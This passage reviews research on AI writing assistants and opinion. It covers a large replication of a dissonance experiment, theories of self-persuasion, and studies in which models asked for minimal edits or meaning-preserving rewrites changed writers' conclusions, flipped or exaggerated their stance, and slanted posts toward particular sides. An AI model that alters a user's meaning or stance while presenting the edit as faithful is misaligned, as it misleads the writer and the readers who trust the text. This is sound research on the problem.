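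In the laboratory, the students read that a university committee was considering the policy and would use their arguments. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, two of which wrote only arguments in favour. In one, the experimenter told students to begin. In the other, the experimenter first said that taking part was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form saying they would get their payment or course credit either way. The third group was also reminded that taking part was voluntary, but suggested other topics for future committees, so its essays took no side on the policy. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then answered the question about the policy again.

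| Average on a scale from 1 to 9 | For the policy, with reminder | For the policy, no reminder | Neutral essay, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support straight after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Writing the essays changed students' attitudes. Among the students who got the reminder, support for the policy was 0.46 points higher after an essay in favour than after a neutral one (d = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). This result comes from the 3,822 students left after the researchers excluded, among others, those who guessed the study's purpose or were about to leave the university. The effect was about the same size when the researchers measured change since the earlier survey (d = 0.31) or averaged four questions about the policy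 instead of using one (d = 0.25). It didn't vary reliably between laboratories.

The effect was small, and the students still firmly opposed the policy after arguing for it. Support also rose by about half a point in the neutral group, perhaps because everyone had just read that a committee was taking the idea seriously. Without the neutral group for comparison, the effect of the essays would have looked twice as large as it was.

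The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The two groups that argued for the policy differed by 0.06 points afterwards (d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect is probably tiny.

### Why psychologists expected freedom to matter

The experiment tested cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and may change a belief to relieve it. The theory predicts that students who argue for higher fees will change their opinions more if they could have refused, because they can't use the experimenter's instructions as an excuse.

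The finding that choice matters goes back to Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*. People who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes more when they were paid less to argue against their own view, whereas people with less freedom changed more when they were paid more.

Their groups had only about ten people each, which was normal. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, examined 104 earlier experiments with this kind of essay and found an average of about 17 people per group. They calculate that an experiment needs 86 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of ordinary size for social psychology (d = 0.43). The largest of the 104 had 70 per group. The experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their design had ten students per group and an effect of d = 2.40,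 which is implausibly large for a short essay. Small experiments can easily produce effects that large by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those results than findings of no effect.

Critics of the replication object that the students who got no reminder felt moderately free, with an average rating near the middle of the scale, so both groups may have felt enough dissonance to change their opinions. Sleegers and colleagues agree that this calls for caution, but they found nine earlier experiments in which the group meant to feel unfree had felt even freer than these students did, and researchers had counted all nine as support for the theory.

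*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the replication data using how free students said they had felt, rather than whether they got the reminder. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom had changed their attitudes. But these feelings weren't randomly assigned and, as Sleegers and colleagues point out, students who strongly opposed the policy may have both felt less free and been harder to persuade. The replication is good evidence that the reminder makes no difference, but not that people would change just as much if they felt truly forced.

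### What this means for optional help

This dispute matters less for writing tools, because hardly anyone feels forced to accept a suggestion. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control. Neither side of the dispute supports the idea that help is harmless because it is optional. If the main analysis is right, feeling in control does not protect writers from the effects of what they write, and if Pauer and colleagues are right, people who feel free are the ones who change.

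However, only 28 of the 3,822 students declined to write at all, although some had been reminded that they could. Among students asked to argue for the policy, the reminder raised the share who refused or departed from the instructions, for example by including an argument against the policy, from 6% to 11%. Users of writing assistants refuse far more often. The Indian and American writers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues rejected almost nine in ten suggestions.

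The students also chose only once, before they started, and those who agreed had to argue for one side. A writer using autocomplete can decide sentence by sentence and can argue for the opposite side throughout. The replication is therefore evidence of how one-sided writing affects opinion, but not of how much one-sided text people will write when a tool only suggests it. Being free to refuse suggestions could still protect writers by reducing that amount.

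The effect sizes are hard to compare for similar reasons. Writing the essays moved students' opinions by about 6% of the scale, whereas using the opinionated assistants in the 2023 experiment moved people's opinions by about 9%, even though their posts were much less one-sided than the essays. This might mean that suggestions have an effect beyond that of writing alone. But the students may also have been harder to persuade, because they had a financial reason to oppose higher fees, while few people have entrenched views about social media.

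### Three explanations of self-persuasion

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that any of three older theories might explain the shift in attitudes: cognitive dissonance, self-perception or biased scanning.

The classic evidence for dissonance is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The researchers then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a research assistant, that the tasks had been fun. Later, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to 5. The average was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 among students who had told nobody anything.

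Festinger and Carlsmith suggested that the strength of dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D stands for all the thoughts that conflict with what the person said and C for all those that fit with it, including any reward. If D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a bigger payment raises C to 4, the ratio falls to 0.5, so the person has less reason to change their mind.

The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The researchers discarded 11 people, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, leaving 20 students in each group. Most of the 11 had become suspicious, refused the job or told the next participant the truth. Such people were probably among the least likely to persuade themselves, so dropping more of them from the $1 group may have exaggerated that group's change in opinion.

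Bem's self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming that people feel discomfort. Someone who hears a student praise a task for $1 will assume that the student means it, but if the payment was $20, they will assume that the student said it for the money. Bem argued that people often judge their own attitudes in the same way. The two theories make such similar predictions that psychologists have struggled to design an experiment to separate them. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that self-perception explains attitude changes after people act roughly in line with their attitude, and dissonance explains changes after they act against it.

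The psychologist Irving Janis proposed biased scanning, the idea that people who have to argue for one side search their memory for reasons that support it and neglect reasons against it. The supporting reasons are then on their minds when they next think about the question. In experiments by Janis and King, which Festinger and Carlsmith summarise, people who improvised a speech against their own opinion changed their opinion more than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one.

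Biased scanning is the simplest explanation of the replication. Both groups that argued for the policy had to search for reasons to support it, so both should have changed their opinions, with or without a reminder. Dissonance and self-perception explain the result less easily, because under either theory people who were ordered to write could attribute what they wrote to the order, and so should have had less reason to change their opinions.

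Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote neutral essays (d = 0.58), which is some evidence for dissonance. But among students who had the reminder and argued for the policy, those who felt more conflicted supported it less afterwards. If conflict drove the change, one would expect them to support it more, although students who changed their minds may have remembered feeling less conflict. Vaidis and colleagues argue that the discomfort counts against self-perception, which doesn't involve any. This seems hasty, because writing the essay could be uncomfortable without the discomfort changing students' opinions.

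Older experiments offer mixed support for biased scanning. In *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy*, people preparing to argue against their own view attended mainly to arguments for the assigned side when they had time to hear only half the material. When they had time to hear all of it, they started with arguments for their own view. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* reports no relation between how much speakers improvised and how much their attitudes changed. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, students paid $1 changed their attitudes more than students paid $20. Raters of their recorded conversations found that the $1 group had argued no more thoroughly or persuasively, so more energetic arguing can't explain the difference.

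The replication doesn't settle the matter either, because it had no group that only read arguments for the policy and it didn't measure which reasons came to mind. Some students may also have taken the request for favourable arguments as a hint about what the university wanted to hear.

### What each explanation predicts for suggestions

Each of these theories has implications for people who accept an autocomplete suggestion, reject it, or only read the same arguments, although none of the theories was about autocomplete. The table also includes the simpler possibility that people change their opinions because they learn something from the arguments.

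| Explanation | Accepts the suggestion | Rejects the suggestion | Only reads the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Moves towards it if it conflicts with their view | No change | No change |
| Self-perception | Moves towards it if they regard the words as their own | No change, or moves away | No change |
| Biased scanning | Moves towards it if they then look for reasons to support it | Depends on which reasons they look for | Moves less than someone who composes arguments |
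| Information alone | Moves towards it | Moves towards it | Moves towards it |

Dissonance theory predicts that opinions change most among people who accept a suggestion they disagree with, since people who already agree have no conflict to resolve. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant's view accepted the least text. Most accepted sentences were probably like the ones P15 took from the critical assistant because they "weren't wrong". Under Fazio and colleagues' division, self-perception would explain the effect of such sentences better than dissonance.

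Self-perception depends on whether writers think of the text as theirs. A writer who attributes an accepted sentence to the tool has no reason to infer their own opinion from it. A lasting mark on AI text could protect the writer's opinion if self-perception explains the effect, but would probably do little if biased scanning explains it.

Under the biased scanning account, accepting a suggestion matters less than what the writer does next. Pressing Tab requires almost no search of memory, and may even replace a search the writer would otherwise have made. P7 accepted a generic sentence about connecting people and then looked for a personal experience to support it. A writer who rejects a suggestion might look for reasons against it, as P5 did, or might stay on its topic and come up with similar points.

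### Which predictions the AI experiments have tested

Autocomplete had a larger effect than a list of arguments, which is relevant to the last column of the table. This counts against the explanation that information alone changed people's opinions, though differences in timing and amount of reading weaken the evidence. The result doesn't help much in choosing among the three theories of self-persuasion, because all of them predict that writing has an effect beyond that of reading. People given the list also wrote an essay afterwards, so the list could have steered their search for arguments too.

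Dissonance and self-perception, at least in their simplest forms, have trouble explaining Dolan's report that attitudes shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. Someone who rejects every suggestion has done nothing that conflicts with their opinion or from which they could infer a new one. Biased scanning and information could both explain the shift. But these people selected themselves, and if some of them wrote the assistant's arguments in their own words, dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning would all predict a change.

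No AI experiment described so far has properly tested the effect of accepting a suggestion, because participants always chose how much to accept. Researchers could adapt Janis and King's design by randomly assigning some people to copy out the assistant's sentences and others to compose their own arguments for the same side. Dissonance and self-perception predict a change in opinion in both groups, since both have argued for that side, while biased scanning predicts a clearly larger change among people who compose their own arguments.

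The second autocomplete experiment recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, so researchers could also use its data to check whether the people whose opinions changed had accepted text that contradicted their earlier answers, as dissonance theory predicts. Even that result would be only suggestive, because people who accept such text may have been open to changing their minds anyway.

If people infer their opinions from what they have written, warning them beforehand that the assistant is biased should give them a reason to discount the text. Such warnings didn't detectably reduce the shift in opinion. Biased scanning more easily explains why a notice after writing also failed, because the reasons people found while writing would still be on their minds. But a notice that few people took seriously would fail under any of these theories.

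## Edits that are meant to leave the meaning alone

A writing tool can leave the arguments to the writer and change only their wording. If biased scanning explains self-persuasion, this limit should mostly protect the writer's opinion, because the writer has searched for reasons before the tool does anything. If self-perception explains it, the limit offers less protection, because an edit can make a hesitant paragraph sound certain, and its author may later reread it and conclude that they were certain. In either case, the limit protects the writer's opinion only if the edits leave the meaning alone.

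In most tests of these edits, a model rewrites a text and researchers analyse the result without showing it to the author. These tests show how a model tends to change a text, but an author might reject the worst changes. Only experiments in which the author reviews the edits can show which changes would reach readers.

### Essays on money and self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues first asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Of these, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The heavy users wrote essays that took neither side 68.9% more often than the 45 people without AI. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 51% of essays.

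However, the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and someone with no firm view about money might both let a model write the essay and be content with a neutral answer. If the lighter users took sides as often as the control group, the increase in neutral answers among all 55 people with access would be only about half as large, which is hard to tell from chance in a study of 100 people.

The heavy users let the model supply content, so their essays can't show what happens when it only edits. To test that, the researchers used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for minimal edits or only grammar fixes. In three other versions of the test,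 they asked the models to improve, finish or expand the essay.

When students revised their own essays, they typically changed their use of any part of speech, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5%. Models asked for minimal edits used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The researchers also computed an embedding of each essay and plotted how far revision moved it. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were largest when models finished or expanded an essay, but grammar fixes and minimal edits also produced smaller shifts of this kind.

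While fixing the grammar of a student's essay, Claude Haiku reversed a comparison. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped "perhaps", and added that America could be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edited argument barely works, because it gives the cars' advantages as a reason to wait. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a conclusion in this way, usually in favour of the cars, but they base this on a qualitative reading of examples.

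The expert comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice, so a model asked to fix only grammar also received requests to change the content. Those requests may have caused some of the changes, but they can't explain all of them, because the shifts in emotional language were even larger when the researchers ran edits without the comments.

### Similar content, less variety

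Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that language models kept the core content of texts they rewrote. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite texts from before ChatGPT, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts. They then scored the similarity between the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, with 1 as the highest possible score. Across all the collections, 87% of the scores were above 0.95.

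Style became more uniform. The researchers gave each text a score for the complexity of its language and measured how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting:

| Change in the variance of complexity | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, "rephrase" | −22% | −21% | −29% |
| Abstracts, grammar and syntax only | −21% | −18% | +23% |
| Stories, "rephrase" | −31% | −16% | −50% |
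| Stories, grammar and syntax only | −25% | −24% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise the effect as a 21% to 50% reduction in variance. Two of the reductions in the table are smaller than that, and variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Because variance is a squared quantity, these percentages also make the changes sound larger than they are. In standard deviations, the same range is about 11% to 29%. Still, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and asking only for grammar corrections didn't reliably preserve more variety than asking for a rephrasing.

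The researchers found a similar trend in nearly 780,000 published texts. Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, since the abstracts had been growing more uniform for years and the amount of AI text in the news articles didn't predict later changes in variety.

Rewriting also changed what a text seemed to reveal about its author. The researchers trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. The classifiers were less accurate on the rewrites, and their errors were skewed. For example, they more often labelled Republicans as Democrats and judged authors to be older. A classifier trained on one kind of prose may be unreliable on another, but the consistent direction of these errors suggests that a rewrite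 can score high on similarity to the original and still change things a reader might care about.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Both teams found that models make different people's writing more alike, as inline suggestions did for Indian and American writers. Their findings about meaning seem to conflict mostly because they measured it against different baselines. Sourati and colleagues asked whether a rewritten text was still close to its original, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether it had moved further than the author would have moved it, and both can be true of the same text.

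Abdulhai and colleagues' plots also show the directions in which essays on a single topic differ most, which magnifies differences that barely affect an overall similarity score. The two sets of texts offered different opportunities for error. An edit can reverse the conclusion of a student's essay for or against self-driving cars, but a short story usually has no such conclusion.

Neither measure directly tests whether an edit preserved the author's claims. Swapping "perks" and "cons" leaves nearly every other word of an essay in place, so the embedding might barely change even though the essay now argues the opposite. Formal rewording could change the embedding a lot without altering any claim. The student's reversed sentence shows that a grammar-only instruction can fail, but to measure how often it fails, readers would have to list the claims in each original and look for them in the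 edited version.

### Rewritten social media posts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, measured stance instead. The researchers gave nine models short Twitter posts on six contested topics and told them to make each post clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". They then asked for an improved, more engaging or more polished version. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. In a parallel test, the models turned single-sentence arguments on eight topics into posts.

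Five classifiers together scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Some rewritten posts landed on the opposite side from the original:

| Posts that changed sides | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, from against to for | 61% | 42% | 36% | 19% |
| Feminism, from for to against | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change, from against to for | 57% | 37% | 29% | 15% |
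| Abortion, from against to for | 17% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Atheism, from for to against | 19% | 11% | 8% | 2% |

The researchers left these reversals out of their main analysis because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own views. The remaining posts also shifted. Gemma 3 12B made them more favourable towards every Twitter topic except atheism, and the other models mostly shifted posts in the same direction. One mildly feminist post about wanting a better world scored 0.70, and Llama 3.1 8B turned it into a proud declaration that scored 0.97. In the parallel test, the models pushed arguments towards gun control and against the death penalty.

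On most topics, most posts stayed on the same side and changed only in how strongly they supported it. University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) overstates this result when it describes the models as having "consistently changed the direction of posts".

Some reversals look like failures to recognise sarcasm. One post exclaimed in capitals that ice cracking in summer was alarming and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The rewrite presented the thinning ice as real news and ended with "#ClimateAction". Asking for a "more engaging" post may also encourage the AI to add enthusiasm that the author didn't express.

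The classifiers could exaggerate the shift. They were right about 82% of the original posts on feminism, and they may have learned to associate a warm, polished tone with support for feminism. But random errors would occur in both directions, so they can't explain why 61% of critical posts changed to supportive and only 0.4% of supportive posts changed to critical. The researchers recommend repeating the test with human participants, which would show how much of the shift people notice and how much they would publish.

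### How a small shift could spread

The same researchers also modelled what might happen if many members of a social network used such a tool. Each person has an original opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it after reading other people's posts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the edited posts they read

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight a person gives to their original opinion. In the simplest version, the tool moves every post a fixed fraction, a, of the way towards the position that it favours. If everyone uses the tool, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the community's average opinion eventually shifts by the tool's one-off effect multiplied by

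(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × a)

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40 and the tool moves posts a tenth of the way towards 0.90, a one-off effect of 0.05. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so the average rises by roughly 0.09. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average rises by 0.24. The effect grows because readers absorb part of the shift and write new posts that reflect it, which the tool then shifts again.

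In simulations using the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users, with 60% of them using Gemma to edit their posts, the eventual shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. The simulations used artificial opinions and assumed that every user of the tool published whatever it produced. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because an author who restores the original meaning removes the shift before anyone else reads the post.

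Telling a model to keep the user's meaning didn't prevent a slant, and a platform's own instructions can evidently create one. The researchers tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which adds context to other people's posts, on 78 posts about abortion. X's model, Grok, supported the post's own side about 24 percentage points more often when the post was against abortion. Most of that gap depended on a single-sentence guideline telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

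### From "agree" to "agree strongly"

Models can also fail to preserve the strength of an opinion even when they preserve its side. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", each with one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that stance. Then the same model, with no record of the first exchange, read the argument and chose which of the five stances it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each combination and calculated the stance preservation rate, the average probability that the model chose the original stance.

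No model scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts, where guessing at random would give 0.2. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.686. The figure for GPT-5.4 is the average of its results for the five stances, in order from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly":

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 ≈ 0.593

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong opinions but hardly ever preserved moderate ones. It usually changed "agree" to "agree strongly" and "disagree" to "disagree strongly". All nine models exaggerated moderate stances more often than they softened strong ones, so the difficulty of telling neighbouring categories apart doesn't fully explain the changes.

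This test is strict, and it doesn't test editing, because the model never saw a draft. Anyone defending a mildly held view in 100 words may sound more committed than they are, and the experiment didn't measure how well human writers would have preserved the same stances. Part of the loss also came from how the arguments were read. When nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether to abandon AI, most of them labelled the "disagree" arguments moderate, while the model classified them as strong. The "agree" arguments had already gone wrong in the writing. Most of the annotators judged all 20 of them to oppose abandoning AI, the reverse of what the researchers had asked for.

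Simple remedies barely changed the rate for GPT-4o mini. Giving examples, shuffling the answer options and asking the model to check its own work left it between 0.569 and 0.589, compared with 0.570 without them. GPT-5.4 improved to 0.637 when prompted to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and to 0.775 with more reasoning effort as well. However, the extra reasoning made it worse at preserving neutrality, and exaggeration was still its most common error.

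### Paragraphs that writers had approved

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, each writer rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of their own. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, and the writer could edit the AI's paragraph before approving it. A separate group of 10,017 people rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which the writer clearly preferred their own version.

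On scales from 0 to 100, readers thought that the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points) and were more confident (7.8). They also found these paragraphs much more informative (23.4) and the writers more optimistic (9.6) and less angry (−3.7). The size of the change depended on how much the writer had supplied:

| What the model received | Average change across 20 scales, in points |
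|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Giving the model a finished paragraph roughly halved the distortion. This somewhat supports a limit on content, although nobody told the models in this part of the research to preserve the meaning.

The AI paragraphs gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers, judged against what the writers had reported about themselves. Yet the writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

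These results seem to contradict those for the neutral essays about money, where AI made opinions look weaker rather than stronger. The difference may be due to what the person provided. A model given only a question may default to a balanced answer, while one given a stance or some reasons writes in support of them, often more firmly than the person would. AI also pulled the posts on feminism towards the same side, whichever side the author was on.

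Writers reviewing AI edits probably catch some of these changes more easily than others. An opponent of abortion would surely notice a new hashtag supporting it. A paragraph that makes the intended argument a little too confidently is much harder to object to, especially when it is also clearer. The writers rarely edited the AI paragraphs, and the shifts were similar whether or not the researchers included those edits in the analysis.

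The researchers tested three remedies in later experiments:

- **Warnings** told writers, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers edited no more than before and were about as likely to prefer the AI text.
- **An instruction** of 113 words told the model to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.
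- **Selection** had the model write several versions, and a second system chose the one whose stance it predicted would seem closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, or by 55%.

The selected paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, and the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Readers tend to see confidence, clarity and extremity together, so a developer who reduces one will probably reduce the others. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to reduce extremity, even though most writers said they didn't want to appear more extreme.

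The distortion also affected readers' own views. Nearly 8,000 more people read paragraphs from the experiment. The AI paragraphs moved them further towards the writer's position than the human ones did, but only where the AI had changed the impression a lot.

### Polite rephrasings in arguments about guns

An earlier experiment had a better result. In October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 supporters and opponents of gun regulation for online conversations (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, which offered three alternatives to some of that person's messages before they were sent. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or send the original.

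Writers accepted a rephrasing about two-thirds of the time. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither person's position on gun policy changed detectably. The researchers had predicted this because they designed the assistant to change tone without pushing a position.

They checked whether rephrasing preserved meaning by sorting messages into topics, such as background checks or school safety, and found the same mix before and after. This is a weak check, because a message for background checks and one against them would count as the same topic. The finding on policy views is better evidence, but it also has limits. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the planned four rephrasing prompts. And if the assistant had made both sides slightly more moderate, the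 two shifts could cancel out in the overall average.

The result conflicts with the 2026 studies less than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues asked what the writers believed, whereas those studies looked at what a text expressed or how readers interpreted it. A text can change while its author's opinion stays the same. In the 2023 experiment on social media, the posts also changed more than their authors' attitudes did.

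The design probably helped as well. "Make this more polite" is a much narrower request than "improve this", and it doesn't favour either side of the gun debate. Writers finished each message before seeing any alternatives and could still choose the original, which appeared next to the new versions, so a change of meaning would have been fairly easy to spot in such a short text. The participants also already disagreed about guns, and many had probably held their views for years, so they could check a rephrasing against those views. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't include an assistant with a general instruction to improve messages.

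It also does not show whether the partners judged each other accurately. Someone who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may think the writer is more open to compromise than the writer really is. Many people would accept the phrase as ordinary courtesy, but it would still have changed what the partner believed about the writer.

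## An editor designed to preserve authorship

The assistant in the gun experiment offered its rephrasings only after the writer had finished a message. Zhang and colleagues built an editor that helps people as they write, and tried to design it so that the text would still feel like the writer's own.

The editor offers text only when the writer clicks a button. One grey sentence then appears at the cursor, and pressing Tab accepts it as far as the next punctuation mark. GPT-4o, which produced the suggestions, was instructed to write exactly one sentence of fewer than 20 words, and the software cut off anything beyond 30 tokens.

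The researchers tested the editor on 176 people from Prolific, who had at least an undergraduate degree and lived in the US, the UK or Canada. Each person wrote three texts of at least 200 words, in an order that varied between participants. One was an email proposing a partnership between two software companies, which everybody wrote without AI. Another was a proposal for a new product feature, for which the editor had a button labelled "Ask AI". The third was a cover letter for a job at a technology company, for which the button was labelled "Ask Emma" and the editor presented Emma as a coach for style and tone.

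Half of the participants also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarised the style of each sample in five points, and the software added this summary to the instructions for generating suggestions for that person.

### Less effort and less ownership

People found the assisted texts easier to write than the email but felt less ownership of them:

| Difference from the unassisted email | Proposal with "Ask AI" | Cover letter with "Ask Emma" |
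|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Quality, as scored by raters (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| AI share of text | +31 points | +28 points |

Chance could explain the lower quality of the cover letters, but probably not the other differences. The AI share is 65 to 80 words per text, or about four complete suggestions. People also made about half as many edits. They were more satisfied with the assisted texts, even though they felt the texts were less theirs. They rated their satisfaction with these texts 5.4 and 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for the email.

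Zhang and colleagues report that matching the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points and the AI share by five percentage points. Both figures are averages over all three texts, including the email, which nobody had help with. The averages for each task are more informative:

| Average ownership (1 to 7) | Email | Proposal | Cover letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without style matching | 5.58 | 4.43 | 4.35 |
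| With style matching | 5.68 | 4.77 | 5.21 |

Style matching clearly helped with the cover letter, where it made a difference of 0.86 points. The 0.34-point difference for the proposal could be due to chance. Style matching also had an average effect of five points on the AI share across the three texts, but the email's share was zero for everyone, so the effect on the two texts written with AI must have been about seven points.

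### The case for short suggestions

Zhang and colleagues draw five recommendations from their editor. Designers should let writers ask for help, keep each suggestion short, match the writer's style, present any AI character as a coach rather than a co-author, and make suggested text look different until the writer accepts it.

There is a good argument for the first two. In the autocomplete experiments, the software controlled when suggestions appeared, and Bhat and colleagues found that they drew writers' attention away from their own plans. A writer who has to click a button for a suggestion can finish a thought first. If the suggestion is short, the writer can read it in full, decide whether to accept its one claim, and still choose what comes next. A paragraph usually contains several connected claims, so a writer who accepts a whole paragraph may end up editing someone else's reasoning.

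The results are consistent with this argument. Participants wrote about 70% of the assisted texts themselves, and their average ownership rating was above the midpoint of the scale in both assisted tasks. With style matching, the average ratings for the cover letter and the email were within half a point of each other, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other research gives some support to the idea that optional help feels less intrusive. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), one writer said that suggestions wouldn't change their sense of ownership because the tool would feel like "just sort of this pop-up window". *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) describes an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they had to accept each AI suggestion than when the software inserted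 it automatically.

### What the experiment did not test

The editor's limits were the same in both assisted tasks. No one received whole paragraphs or automatic suggestions, so the results can't show whether the limits protected ownership. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their recommendations as guidance for designers rather than causal claims. Their main evidence for short suggestions is that ownership fell but didn't disappear, which would probably be true of any tool that left people to write 70% of the text.

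Each kind of help also came with a different kind of text, so the comparison between the proposal and the email combines the effect of AI with the effect of writing a proposal. People might feel less ownership of a proposal than of an email even if they wrote both alone. The cover letter was also about an invented job history. Two of the four ownership questions are about personal and emotional connection, which may be hard to feel with a letter about somebody else's career. Because the texts differed, the slightly smaller drop for the cover letter doesn't show that a coach is better than a plain "Ask AI" button.

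Style matching is the only feature that the researchers assigned at random, so the evidence for it is stronger. But only the style-matching group provided a writing sample, and people in that group may have felt more ownership because they had contributed something or because they expected the tool to sound like them. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) calls the second possibility "placebo-personalization" and proposes that just labelling a tool as personalised might have a similar effect. Researchers could rule out both explanations by collecting a sample from everyone and using it for only half of them.

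The length limit also did little to restrict what the suggestions said. Participants were told that Emma would help them refine their own drafts, but the model had hidden instructions to write a new sentence and cover any key points the writer had missed, such as skills or enthusiasm for the company. The researchers noticed that some suggestions without style matching expressed more confidence than the surrounding text supported.

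Zhang and colleagues did not measure stance or attitude. Their tasks gave them little reason to, because participants were unlikely to have political views on topics such as a partnership between two fictional software companies. The results therefore show how people feel about a text, but not whether this kind of editor would protect their opinions.

### Why style matching can raise ownership and reliance together

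With style matching, people accepted more AI text yet felt more ownership. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sentence in the writer's own voice feels like an extension of what they meant to say, so they are happier to accept it and to call it theirs.

This is plausible, and often harmless. Someone who wants to say they enjoy solving problems loses little if the tool phrases it the way they would have. But an unfamiliar phrase can prompt a writer to stop and check a suggestion. If style matching removes such phrases, the writer may accept more sentences without examining the claims in them.

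There is some evidence that people consider style when deciding which suggestions to accept. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter and could press Tab to see up to five suggestions at a time. Two of every five contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Participants described choosing suggestions that were relevant or, as one put it, "sounded like something I would write". All of them noticed that the tool made mistakes, but some apparently accepted suggestions with mistakes and didn't correct them.

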